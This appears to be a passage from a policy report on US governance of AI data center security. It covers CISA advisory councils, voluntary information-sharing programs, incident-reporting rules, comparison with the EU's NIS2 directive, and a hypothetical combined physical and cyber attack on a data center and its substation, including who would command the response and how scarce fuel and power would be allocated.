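The uses in the last column are only possibilities. As of early December 2026, CISA does not appear to have announced a council for data centers, or one that joins them with utilities. There is a clear need for one. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a nonprofit for cross-sector planning, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers and data center operators were among the industries without a natural home in the old system. Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that CISA's October strategy mentions AI only briefly.

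A cross-sector council would be the most useful for data centers, though its advice would not be binding. Before a crisis, it could bring electric, water and telephone companies together with a cloud provider to compare the lists of critical customers they draw up under CI Fortify.

Industries largely chose their own representatives under CIPAC. Under ANCHOR-CI, sector agencies can recommend members, but the CISA director approves or removes each one and can appoint others. The director could therefore add a data center landlord to the information technology council even if the cloud companies already on it had not invited one. A seat would let the landlord take part in planning, but it would probably not settle which sector the company belongs to for incident reporting, because council membership is separate from the scope of the reporting law.

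The Foundation for Defense of Democracies sees advantages in giving the director this power, because CISA could assemble a group quickly when a threat appears, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives. CISA's advisers complained in 2022 that some sectors were much better than others at supporting national work on risk. Murray raises the concern that federal control could make the councils less independent and their discussions less candid. A company might criticize CISA less freely if the director could remove it from a council. CISA could ease that concern by publishing rules for choosing and removing members, as the foundation recommends.

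DHS left many of these details for later bylaws, including ethics rules, meeting procedures and record keeping. The number of councils could also be a problem. A small water utility that cools a data center might have only two people who could attend all the sector, regional and cross-sector meetings it is invited to. A separate law, not the exemption from open-meeting rules, protects companies from being sued over the threat information they share. That law was due to expire in December, according to Geller (2026), in *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

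### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Without waiting for DHS, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. The nonprofit plans for emergencies affecting several industries. It grew out of an executive group that had advised the Biden and first Trump administrations, according to CyberMaterial. Its chairman, Ben Flatgard of JPMorgan Chase, argued that companies run most US infrastructure and must take responsibility for protecting it.

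For its first 18 months, the alliance planned to study technologies that many industries share, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables, and to write procedures for a national emergency that strikes several kinds of infrastructure at once. It would also help the government counter foreign adversaries and advise on new laws. It plans regional trials of how companies restore service together, and has been working with CISA to add cooperation between sectors to the agency's guides for responding to cyber incidents.

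Several utilities that matter to data centers belong to the alliance, including American Electric Power, NextEra Energy, Xcel Energy and Southern California Edison, according to T&D World. Chief executives from six more sectors, including health care and the defense industrial base, joined on November 25, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, and the alliance now covers twelve of the sixteen sectors. Information technology was among the first six sectors, so the alliance could host a trial in which a cloud company and its power supplier practice for the same outage.

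The alliance cannot replace CISA. Brian Harrell, who once led infrastructure security there, warned that industry groups working without federal oversight lack the government's intelligence and protection from antitrust law. Competitors that agreed on how to divide scarce transformers or diesel might be accused of illegal collusion. The alliance also has no public authority to decide whether a hospital or a data center gets power first. It says it welcomes small companies, but a town utility can spare fewer people for its working groups than Duke Energy can. Hackers target small utilities too, as in the Volt Typhoon intrusion in Littleton, Massachusetts.

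### Lead agencies before the cuts

CISA and the other lead agencies had trouble coordinating even when they had more staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that CISA had not assessed whether its programs for the communications sector worked. Montgomery said in April 2026 that CISA still had not acted on the resulting recommendation. In 2022 GAO found that most lead agencies had not measured how far their sectors had adopted recommended security practices. Funding was already part of the problem, since GAO found in 2023 that the agencies lacked the money to do their jobs fully.

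GAO also reviewed the agencies' assessments of the risks of using AI in infrastructure. By January 2024, the agencies had submitted assessments covering sixteen sectors and one subsector, all of which identified ways that companies used AI. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none measured both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be, so the agencies could not properly match remedies to risks. The agencies had only 90 days to prepare the assessments, and DHS's instructions were incomplete.

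Those assessments dealt with AI as a tool, for example in surveillance, and did not examine whether attackers could disable the data centers that run it. They are still relevant because a federal plan to protect the most important data centers would require the same kind of judgment. DHS agreed in 2024 to improve its instructions. As of February 2026, it had not finished and expected to do so by the end of March 2027.

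DHS told GAO that the delay occurred because the government had paused implementation of NSM-22 while the White House reviewed infrastructure policy. The pause also affects much of CISA's other work. The memorandum may still be in force, but agencies have had little reason to complete the two-year plans it requires. The White House expected to issue final guidance in June 2026, and agencies would then need time to carry it out.

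The last completed National Infrastructure Protection Plan dates from 2013, before the current boom in AI data centers. In 2024, DHS promised to publish a replacement in 2025, but it did not. According to Montgomery, the wait for the national plan delayed the sector plans. CISA gave GAO a new plan for the communications sector in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find a public copy in April 2026, so a data center owner could not easily use it.

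Montgomery wants Congress to pass a law requiring new national and sector plans every two years, so that a White House review could not suspend the deadlines. Congress would also have to pay for people to write the plans. If it restored CISA's old budget without this requirement, the agency could get its staff back and data center owners could still be left with a plan from 2013.

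## Is voluntary cooperation enough?

Even a fully staffed CISA could only ask most data center owners to improve their security. Companies already share a lot of information about hackers, because a warning takes little effort to give and every recipient can use it. They have less reason to buy a spare transformer that would mostly benefit their customers. The Trump administration relies mainly on voluntary programs, and much of industry prefers them. Supporters of binding rules think that without them, companies will spend too little on protection and keep quiet about attacks.

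### Who bears the cost of an outage

Data center owners already pay for a lot of protection because they sell reliability. The Uptime Institute, an industry body that rates data centers, expects at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many owners seek its ratings though no law requires it. That much fuel covers an ordinary power cut but would not have lasted through the four-day outage some customers had after the Moore County shootings.

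When a cloud service fails, the contract usually gives customers a credit on their bill but does not compensate them for lost business. A hospital that postpones surgery or a shop that cannot take payments therefore bears most of its own loss. The data center's owner has little financial reason to count those losses when it decides how much protection to buy.

The figures in this example are invented. An operator can cut the yearly chance of a weeklong outage from 4 percent to 1 percent by paying for a second substation connection, a spare transformer and more fuel. The outage would cost the operator $100 million and everyone else $400 million.

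| | Operator alone | Operator and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one outage | $100 million | $500 million |
| Average yearly loss avoided (3 percent of the loss) | $3 million | $15 million |
| Yearly cost of the protection | $6 million | $6 million |
| Net yearly result | $3 million loss | $9 million gain |

The operator would not buy the protection, although it is worth more than twice its cost. Customers could make up the difference, since they and the public would save an average of $12 million a year. A tenant leasing the whole building could require the protection in its lease. Thousands of cloud customers would find this much harder, because each would benefit whether or not it paid, and few could check that the spare transformer existed. A rival that skipped the expense could also charge less.

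The operator would buy the protection if contracts made it pay half of everyone else's losses, because it would then save $9 million a year on average. A company that trains its own models is already in a similar position, because it would suffer most of the financial damage from losing the campus. The economic case for a mandate is therefore stronger for a data center that serves many outside customers than for a training site, unless the government wants to protect the training site for national security reasons.

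Insurers could give owners another incentive by charging lower premiums for better-protected sites. But WilmerHale advises owners to check whether their policies exclude war and state-backed cyber operations. An insurer that doesn't cover such attacks has no reason to lower premiums for companies that prepare for them.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The administration's main new voluntary program deals with software flaws. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. It coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative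 for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

AI models can find software flaws faster than people can check them, and several people may report the same one. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then open cases in VINCE, CISA's platform for coordinating the disclosure and repair of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle is also meant to quickly give software makers and infrastructure operators information about the most urgent repairs.

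Gold Eagle is operating, but the government does not appear to have published how many flaws it has helped fix. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that Gold Eagle could provide "real value" if the government ran it well. She also warned that the Carnegie Mellon University team behind VINCE had too few analysts, and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned this work.

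Data centers may not be the first to benefit from Gold Eagle. Treasury's statements suggest an early emphasis on banks, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Companies can also choose whether to share what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, called participation one of the program's biggest challenges.

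The order limits the clearinghouse to finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse could help a data center repair the software that runs its chillers, or a utility repair its control systems, but it has no role in posting guards, protecting substations or securing fuel. The order also tells CISA to help local utilities get cybersecurity tools, but provides nothing for physical protection.

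The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by DHS with help from the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director. Its members would exchange warnings about threats to AI across the infrastructure sectors. The center could also circulate reports of drones or intruders, as the electricity industry's center does with physical threats, but the plan did not require this. As of early December 2026, DHS does not appear to have opened the center.

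### The 2015 information-sharing law

Much voluntary sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 but separate from the agency CISA. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing signs of a cyber threat or ways to stop one. It also provides antitrust protection, confidentiality and some protection from regulators, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm advises companies joining Gold Eagle to check whether the act covers everything they plan to share.

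The act covers threats to computers, including industrial controllers. It would probably cover a data center that shared the malicious commands an intruder had sent to its chillers, but probably not one that told its neighbors about a stranger photographing the substation. A 2002 law partly fills the gap by letting companies give DHS details of physical weaknesses without exposing those details to public records requests. It does not protect what a cloud company tells its power supplier directly.

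CISA 2015 is in force only until December 11, 2026. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, usually in temporary spending laws. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep a House provision that would renew the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that the signatories included the main associations of investor-owned, public and cooperative electric utilities.

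The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. He wants any long-term renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Before the midterm elections, Roll Call reported that a Democratic majority in the Senate could make an updated law possible. But Gary Peters, the Democrat who sponsored two renewal bills, is retiring.

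Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. This suggests that established partners share because they find it useful, though they may also have expected Congress to restore the protection. Daniel thought uncertainty about renewal might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Many data center landlords would be newcomers, so the uncertainty could affect them more.

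### Why classified warnings are hard to pass on

Some of the best warnings come from classified intelligence, which the government cannot easily share with a landlord or a town utility. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first, and trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents second. The paper urges the government to share classified intelligence with AI developers and to invest in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially, as in the numerical example.

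Several people who wrote the agenda work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclosed that its recommendations could enlarge their market. Others work for RAND, a research organization, which had independent reviewers check for bias. This conflict of interest matters more for the agenda's calls for audits and security testing than for its call to share intelligence.

A classified warning can reveal how an agency obtained it. If only a few hackers knew of a planned attack, they could infer from a sudden change in the target's defenses that someone was listening. The person receiving the warning normally needs a security clearance, which can take months to get, and an approved place to read it. The engineer who runs the chillers usually has neither, so a cleared executive may be unable to explain to them why the company must cut off a supplier's remote access that afternoon.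 AI companies also employ many foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a US clearance.

Agencies can remove the secret details from a warning and share the rest, but the result may be too vague to act on. For a data center, the warning may also need to reach the operator, the tenant and the power company. The agenda concentrates on AI developers, and giving a developer's security chief a clearance would not help the owner of the substation. The FBI's 2023 alert to Littleton, Massachusetts, shows that a usable warning can reach even a small utility. Mandates on industry would do little to get usable warnings to the companies that need them, because the government holds the information.

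### Incident reporting under the 2022 law

Congress decided in 2022 that it could not rely on companies to report serious cyberattacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts that the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) followed the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers used a software update to enter federal agencies and companies. The government learned of the campaign in December 2020 largely because one victim, the security company FireEye, chose to disclose its own breach, which another company might not have done.

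Under the proposed rule, a company would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. If a company failed to report, CISA could ask for the information, then subpoena it, and finally ask the Justice Department to sue. The law generally bars regulators from using the reports to punish the company for the incident.

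None of these duties is in force yet. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final rule and its own later target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*). Meanwhile, CISA has added questions about attackers' methods to its existing incident form (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

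CIRCIA would help the government learn more about attacks, but it would not require data centers to install fences or update their software. It also covers only unauthorized interference with computers. Gunfire at a substation would not have to be reported under it, even if the shooting cut a data center's power, and an accident like the October 2025 Amazon outage probably would not either.

### Government contracts

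A federal agency can make better security a condition of buying from a data center company, as the Defense Department does. Civilian agencies rely mainly on FedRAMP for cloud services and on basic security clauses in ordinary contracts. These terms usually cover only the systems that handle the agency's work.

Some federal contract terms also cover a contractor's private business. A 2018 law generally bars agencies from doing business with companies that rely on certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even if only to serve private customers. Congress could use the same method to require backup power or guards throughout a contractor's data centers.

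Congress came closer to setting physical standards in a 2023 law on data centers used by federal agencies. The law called for minimum requirements for new facilities, including protection against hackers, intruders, power failures and natural disasters. It applied to agencies' own data centers and, where practicable, to those that contractors ran for them. It lapsed in the fall of 2026. In November, GAO urged Congress to renew or replace it (Briseño, 2026). Agencies can still negotiate similar protections in individual contracts, but an agency with little expertise may not know what to ask for.

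### Foreign investors and suppliers

The government has stronger powers when a data center deal involves a foreign investor. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review purchases of American businesses and of some property near military bases. It can also review a minority investment in a company with critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. WilmerHale explains that a board seat or access to private technical information can be enough to trigger a review. The committee can approve a deal on conditions, such as keeping the investor away from the control room, and penalize a company that breaks those conditions.

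Rules on suppliers are also binding but narrow. Executive Order 14421 covers some foreign-linked equipment for the bulk power system, depending on the Energy Department's decisions, but excludes local distribution. The Justice Department's data rules can restrict a foreign supplier's or employee's access to sensitive American data. These measures could keep a hostile company out of a data center, but they would do little about weak passwords or the lack of a spare transformer at an American-owned site with American equipment.

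### Europe's NIS2 directive

The European Union requires many data center companies to protect themselves as well as report attacks. Its NIS2 directive took effect in January 2023 and gave member countries until October 2024 to write it into national law. It generally covers cloud and data center providers with at least 50 employees, or with annual turnover and assets each above €10 million. Senior managers must approve the company's security measures and can be held liable for failures.

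| | CIRCIA, under the proposed rule | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
| Cybersecurity measures | None required | Risk management, backups, supplier checks and staff training |
| Power and physical security | None required | Protection from intruders and power failures, with contracts for emergency fuel where appropriate |
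| Enforcement | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Inspections, orders and fines; for the most important companies, the maximum must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European rules address the fuel problem that the US clearinghouse leaves out. But their data center category does not cover a facility that a company runs only for itself, so a developer training AI models in its own building could fall outside it. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 member countries that they had not fully put the directive into law. It is too early to say whether NIS2 has reduced the damage from attacks.

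Large American cloud companies already have to follow these rules in Europe, and Britain is moving toward similar ones. This weakens any claim that these companies couldn't follow such rules in the United States, though a small American data center landlord would have to start from scratch.

### Industry's case against mandates, and the reply

Companies complain most about duplication. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that a defense contractor with a clearance must already report incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours, while a public company has four days to tell investors about a serious incident. CIRCIA would add another report while the same staff might still be trying to remove the attackers. Industry groups and members of Congress also objected to the breadth of CISA's proposal. The proposal relied partly on sector plans from 2015 that were not written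 to determine whom to regulate.

The government can answer part of this complaint. CIRCIA allows a company to skip the separate report if it has already reported much the same information to another agency that has an agreement to share it with CISA, so the exception will help only if agencies sign those agreements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

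CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, a modest average of about $4,400 for each covered organization. Most organizations would have little to report, so those that suffered attacks would pay much more than the average.

Opponents also argue that detailed rules become outdated and that companies share less candidly when a regulator may see what they say. Both concerns have merit. NERC's standards have lagged behind new threats, and its information center withholds voluntary reports from its enforcement staff. Neither concern rules out a basic duty to report attacks or keep backup power. Voluntary programs are also not always as optional as they look. Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier* suggests that AI security tools could become a baseline expectation that companies' existing contracts did not anticipate.

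In November 2026, House Republicans introduced four bills, including one that would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not enforce its recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Another bill would write DHS's responsibility for the information technology sector into law. Neither bill would require private data centers to improve their defenses.

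The pipeline industry is the closest American example of voluntary security failing. Before 2021 the Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline cybersecurity. Colonial Pipeline had postponed a voluntary federal review of its defenses, a delay its chief executive attributed to the pandemic and an office move. In May 2021 criminals attacked the company's business computers, and for several days the company shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. No one can know whether the review would have prevented the attack.

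Within weeks, the agency ordered pipeline companies to report incidents, and that July it issued detailed security requirements. Operators protested that some did not suit industrial equipment. A year later the agency rewrote the requirements to specify results, such as keeping an attack on office computers from reaching the pipeline's controls, and let each company decide how to achieve them.

Congress could write a similar rule for data centers that support essential services. The rule could require a site that serves hospitals to keep serving them for a set number of days without the grid, and let the owner choose between more fuel and a backup site elsewhere. The government would still have to decide who pays when the main benefit is military. An inspector would also have to test the arrangements, because a fuel contract is of little use if the supplier has promised the same trucks to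 other customers.

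## Who would be in charge during a combined attack?

No single official would command the response to a combined attack on an AI data center and its power supply. The sheriff would control the scene, the FBI would look for the attackers, CISA would help clean up hacked computers, and the utility would repair its own equipment. A federal group would coordinate the agencies but could not overrule them. Only the president could settle a dispute between two cabinet departments, and presidents have limited power over the companies.

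In a hypothetical case, a 1-gigawatt AI data center in a rural county mostly trains models, but it also stores patient records for a hospital chain and runs some unclassified military software. One substation feeds the site and the nearest town, which has a hospital. An Army base 20 miles away depends on the same utility.

### The first hour

At 2 a.m., damage to the substation cuts power to the data center and the town. Batteries keep the servers running until the diesel generators start. The data center's operator knows the power has failed but not why. Staff in the utility's control room see that equipment has failed and send a crew. A few minutes later, a guard spots a drone over the data center and calls 911. The county dispatcher now has two calls that may be related.

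Sheriff's deputies can close roads, search for suspects and keep people away from the substation. American emergency services use a common command system, in which the first senior responder takes charge of a scene and shares command as other agencies arrive. That command covers the police, firefighters and medics at the scene, but not the utility's control room or the data center's servers.

The sheriff and the utility could soon disagree about access to the substation. Deputies would want to seal it to protect evidence and because an attacker might still be nearby, while the repair crew would want to get in. Police1 describes the same problem inside the data center, where restoring service could destroy evidence, and raises the question of who at the company can make decisions after hours. If a generator caught fire, the fire chief could also order the others shut down, as firefighters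 did at an Amazon site in the UAE, even if the operator had no other power.

The police can only watch the drone and look for its pilot unless an officer with the right certification and equipment is close by. The sheriff may tell everyone to stay indoors while the operator wants technicians outside checking the generators. The operator controls its staff, but deputies can generally keep people out of a dangerous area, so the technicians would probably have to wait.

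### The utility finds an intruder

At 5 a.m. the utility discovers that someone has broken into its control network. Its staff do not yet know whether the intruder had anything to do with the substation. The utility must quickly report a serious intrusion to CISA and to the electricity industry's information center. It must also send the Energy Department an emergency report, within an hour for the most serious cyber and physical attacks. The data center has no similar duty while CISA's reporting rule awaits approval. By dawn, federal officials may know more than the sheriff about the utility's network but very little about the data center's.

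President Obama divided the federal work in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which he signed in July 2016. His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*). The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names three lead agencies:

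- the FBI, working with a joint task force of investigators, leads the "threat response", which includes collecting evidence, identifying the attackers and disrupting their operations;
- DHS, now acting through CISA, leads the "asset response", which includes helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk;
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes analyzing the threat and identifying what the government does not know.

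A government message quoted in Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compared a cyberattack to arson, with the asset responders as the firefighters. Their aims can conflict with those of investigators. The FBI might ask the utility to leave the intruder's access open for a few hours to see where it leads, while CISA might urge the utility to close it at once. Under the directive, federal responders are to balance the investigation against public safety and the need to restore service, but it sets no order of priority. The utility owns the network, so it would make the final choice unless there were a court order or an emergency order.

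The FBI would also investigate the damage to the substation, so its agents are the most likely to work out whether the damage, the intrusion and the drone are connected.

The data center might be among the last to hear about an intrusion at its utility. Under PPD-41, federal agencies generally defer to the victim of a cyberattack about whether to notify other affected companies, and the utility may want to say little until its lawyers have looked at the evidence. Meanwhile, the data center's staff might prepare to reconnect to a grid whose controls are still compromised. A contract requiring the utility to warn its largest customers of such an intrusion would fix this without a new law.

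### The coordination group and its ten-year-old plan

By mid-morning, federal agencies would probably form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House committees can order one, and any two agencies that regularly deal with major cyber incidents can request one. The government must form one if a significant cyberattack hits a company on the DHS list of companies where such an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. DHS does not publish the list, so the sheriff would not know whether the utility was on it.

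The group coordinating the response would include the FBI, CISA, the intelligence director's office and the Energy Department. It could also invite state officials, the utility and the data center. Because this attack also has physical effects, the *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* calls for a combined group that includes whichever agency is managing those effects. Otherwise, two groups could send the utility competing requests.

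The combined group still would have no commander. PPD-41 says the group is meant "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". If CISA wanted the data center reconnected and the Energy Department wanted it to stay off the grid, the group could discuss the disagreement but could not order either agency to give way. The dispute would go to an interagency committee called the Cyber Response Group and, if necessary, to cabinet officials and the president.

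The government has formed these groups before, including after the SolarWinds attack in 2020, but no publicly known group has handled a cyberattack and a physical attack together. The government can also depart from the directive in practice. After criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response, although CISA led asset response and the Transportation Security Administration oversaw pipeline security. CISA's acting director told senators that the company had not contacted his agency and that the FBI had brought CISA in.

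PPD-41 also ordered DHS to write a national cyber incident response plan. DHS finished it in December 2016, before CISA or the Office of the National Cyber Director existed. CISA published a draft update for comment in December 2024, but two years later no final version appears to be public. The directive is also out of date in places. It names a DHS center that has since become part of CISA. It also names an intelligence center whose work would move to other offices under plans the intelligence director announced in 2025.

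The White House's plan to regroup its cyber staff under two security councils could make disputes easier to settle if everyone knows which council decides. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has also written guidance for its staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. The guidance may help CISA's leaders decide faster, but it does not give them power over other agencies.

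### Emergency powers

By noon the utility has found that repairs will take weeks, though it can bring in some electricity over another line. The governor has asked for federal help, and four federal powers are now relevant.

| Power | What starts it | Whom it binds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid security emergency order, under section 215A of the Federal Power Act | The president identifies in writing a cyberattack or physical attack that threatens or harms important parts of the grid (severe solar storms also count) | NERC, and owners, operators and users of critical or defense critical electric infrastructure | Lasts up to 15 days, but the Energy Secretary can renew it while the emergency continues |
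| Section 202(c) order, under the same act | The Energy Secretary finds a power shortage or another grid emergency | Mainly companies that generate or transmit power | Lasts up to 90 days at a time if it conflicts with environmental rules |
| Disaster or emergency declaration, under the Stafford Act | The president, usually after a governor asks | Federal agencies, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can assign to help | Aid goes mainly to governments and some nonprofits |
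| Defense support of civil authorities | A civilian agency asks and the Secretary of Defense approves | Military units | Federal troops generally cannot enforce civilian law |

The Energy Secretary would probably use section 202(c) first, because it does not require proof of an attack. The Secretary could order a neighboring power company to send electricity or keep a plant running. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used the same authority to let some grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. A similar order here could make it harder for this site to buy diesel, because other data centers might be running their generators on the same supply.

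No president is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency. Declaring one would give the Energy Secretary broader powers in this case, including some over grid users, so the Secretary could arguably order the data center to stay off the grid. The White House would first have to decide whether the intrusion or the damage met the legal test. A substation that feeds one campus and one town might not be important enough to the wider grid to meet it, unless the Energy Department had already designated the equipment as serving a critical defense site.

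A federal emergency order could conflict with the utility's plan for restoring power. Suppose the utility can deliver 60 megawatts. The town, including its hospital and water plant, needs 30, and the base needs 40. The utility's plan might put the whole town first, while the Energy Secretary might order full power for the base. The utility would probably have to follow a valid federal order, even though part of the town would still have no power. Neither choice would leave anything for the data center, which normally uses 1,000 megawatts.

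### Fuel for a gigawatt

The data center would need an extraordinary amount of diesel to replace the grid. Generator Source, an equipment dealer, publishes a chart on which a 2-megawatt generator burns about 142 gallons an hour at full load. A gigawatt would take 500 of them:

- 500 generators × 142 gallons an hour = 71,000 gallons an hour;
- 71,000 gallons × 24 hours = about 1.7 million gallons a day;
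- 1.7 million gallons ÷ 8,000 gallons in a typical large tanker = about 213 deliveries a day.

A tanker would have to arrive every seven minutes, day and night. If each truck made four round trips a day, the site would need more than 50 trucks. If each truck took half an hour to unload, four or five would be unloading at any moment, inside an area where police were still looking for a drone pilot. The site would use about 1 percent of the diesel and heating oil that the United States burns in a day. The same fuel could run a 2-megawatt generator at each of 500 hospitals.

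An operator would probably not try to run the whole site this way. A company can save its progress on a training run and stop, and some may not buy backup generators for training computers. If the operator kept only 100 megawatts running for the hospitals' records, the military software and the cooling they need, it would need about 21 fuel deliveries a day. The operator would have to know in advance which machines it could turn off, and the tenants would have to agree.

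### Who gets fuel and power first

No federal official has a standing duty to rank the data center against the hospital and the base. The utility decides which customers get power back first, usually under plans it discusses with state and local officials. Fuel companies start by following their contracts. A governor can use emergency powers to change the order of deliveries, and some states can reserve part of the fuel supply for priority users. Through its CI Fortify program, CISA asks utilities to choose their priority customers, but the program does not reconcile those choices with fuel suppliers' priorities.

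The conflict over fuel might take a few days to appear. A data center with only the 12 hours of fuel that the Uptime Institute expects would need deliveries by the first afternoon. Hospital accreditors ask hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help, though not necessarily to store that much fuel. The Army requires its bases to be able to power critical missions for 14 days. The data center, which has the weakest claim to fuel, could therefore ask first and take most of the available trucks before a hospital knew it had a problem.

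FEMA can buy fuel for a hospital or a public water plant, often through the Defense Logistics Agency, which also supplies military bases. A commercial data center ordinarily cannot get this aid. The Energy Department coordinates federal help with energy supplies after a disaster, but if FEMA and a base ordered from the same fuel terminal on the same day, someone would have to choose between them. State officials could decide which trucks got police escorts, but they could not easily redirect fuel that the military had already bought.

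Hospitals, police departments and other important users can register their phone and data lines in advance through a CISA program, and federal rules require carriers to restore those lines first. There is no equivalent national register for electricity. Such a register could list the hospitals' records and the military software in this data center without giving the whole building priority. The operator would then receive enough power for those services and leave the training computers off.

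Even with a register, someone would have to settle hard cases. The governor is best placed to choose among local civilian users, because state officials already run disaster response and answer to the people who lose power. But a governor cannot judge the value of a classified mission and might undervalue services used by people in other states. The Defense Department and CISA should therefore be able to ask for a higher ranking, and the White House should decide if the governor refuses. The Energy Secretary could use an emergency order to carry out a decision about power.

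### What the military could do

The sheriff has asked for soldiers to guard the substation. The governor could send the state's National Guard within hours. Federal troops would normally come only after a request through FEMA or another civilian agency, and the Secretary of Defense would first weigh the cost, the legal limits and the effect on military readiness.

The local base commander could act sooner. A rule called immediate response authority lets commanders help save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage when local officials ask and there is no time to wait for approval. They must reconsider the need for help within 72 hours. The commander might lend the hospital a generator but would be less likely to send fuel to a data center while the base was short of power.

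Military equipment would help small sites most. The Army has a battalion that supplies emergency electricity. Its larger generators produce less than a megawatt each, so a few could run a hospital, but this data center would need more than a thousand. Military cyber teams could also help the utility if the government approved a request, though they would have to learn an unfamiliar network during an emergency.

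Federal troops and Guard members under the governor would have separate chains of command. The governor and the Secretary of Defense can agree to put one officer in charge of both, which reduces the risk of conflicting orders. That officer would command only the military forces.

### Whether the Super Intelligence Force has a role

President Trump announced a group called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal work on AI. It has some role in protecting infrastructure, but its publicly known work is advising and coordinating. Nothing made public puts it in charge of responding to an attack.

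Trump's announcement listed "Critical Infrastructure Providers" among those the Force would deal with, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The Force is also due to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures and to recommend improvements, some of which may use existing government powers. Its first report is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

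According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy of the Force's charter before the White House had released official details of the Force's powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the reported charter covers AI-related risks to energy infrastructure and emergency services, among other fields. The Force is to work with DHS, so CISA, which is part of DHS, could take part even though the White House has left it out of public discussions. The topics in the charter suggest that the Force is more concerned with AI-related threats to the grid than with the effects of a grid attack on AI.

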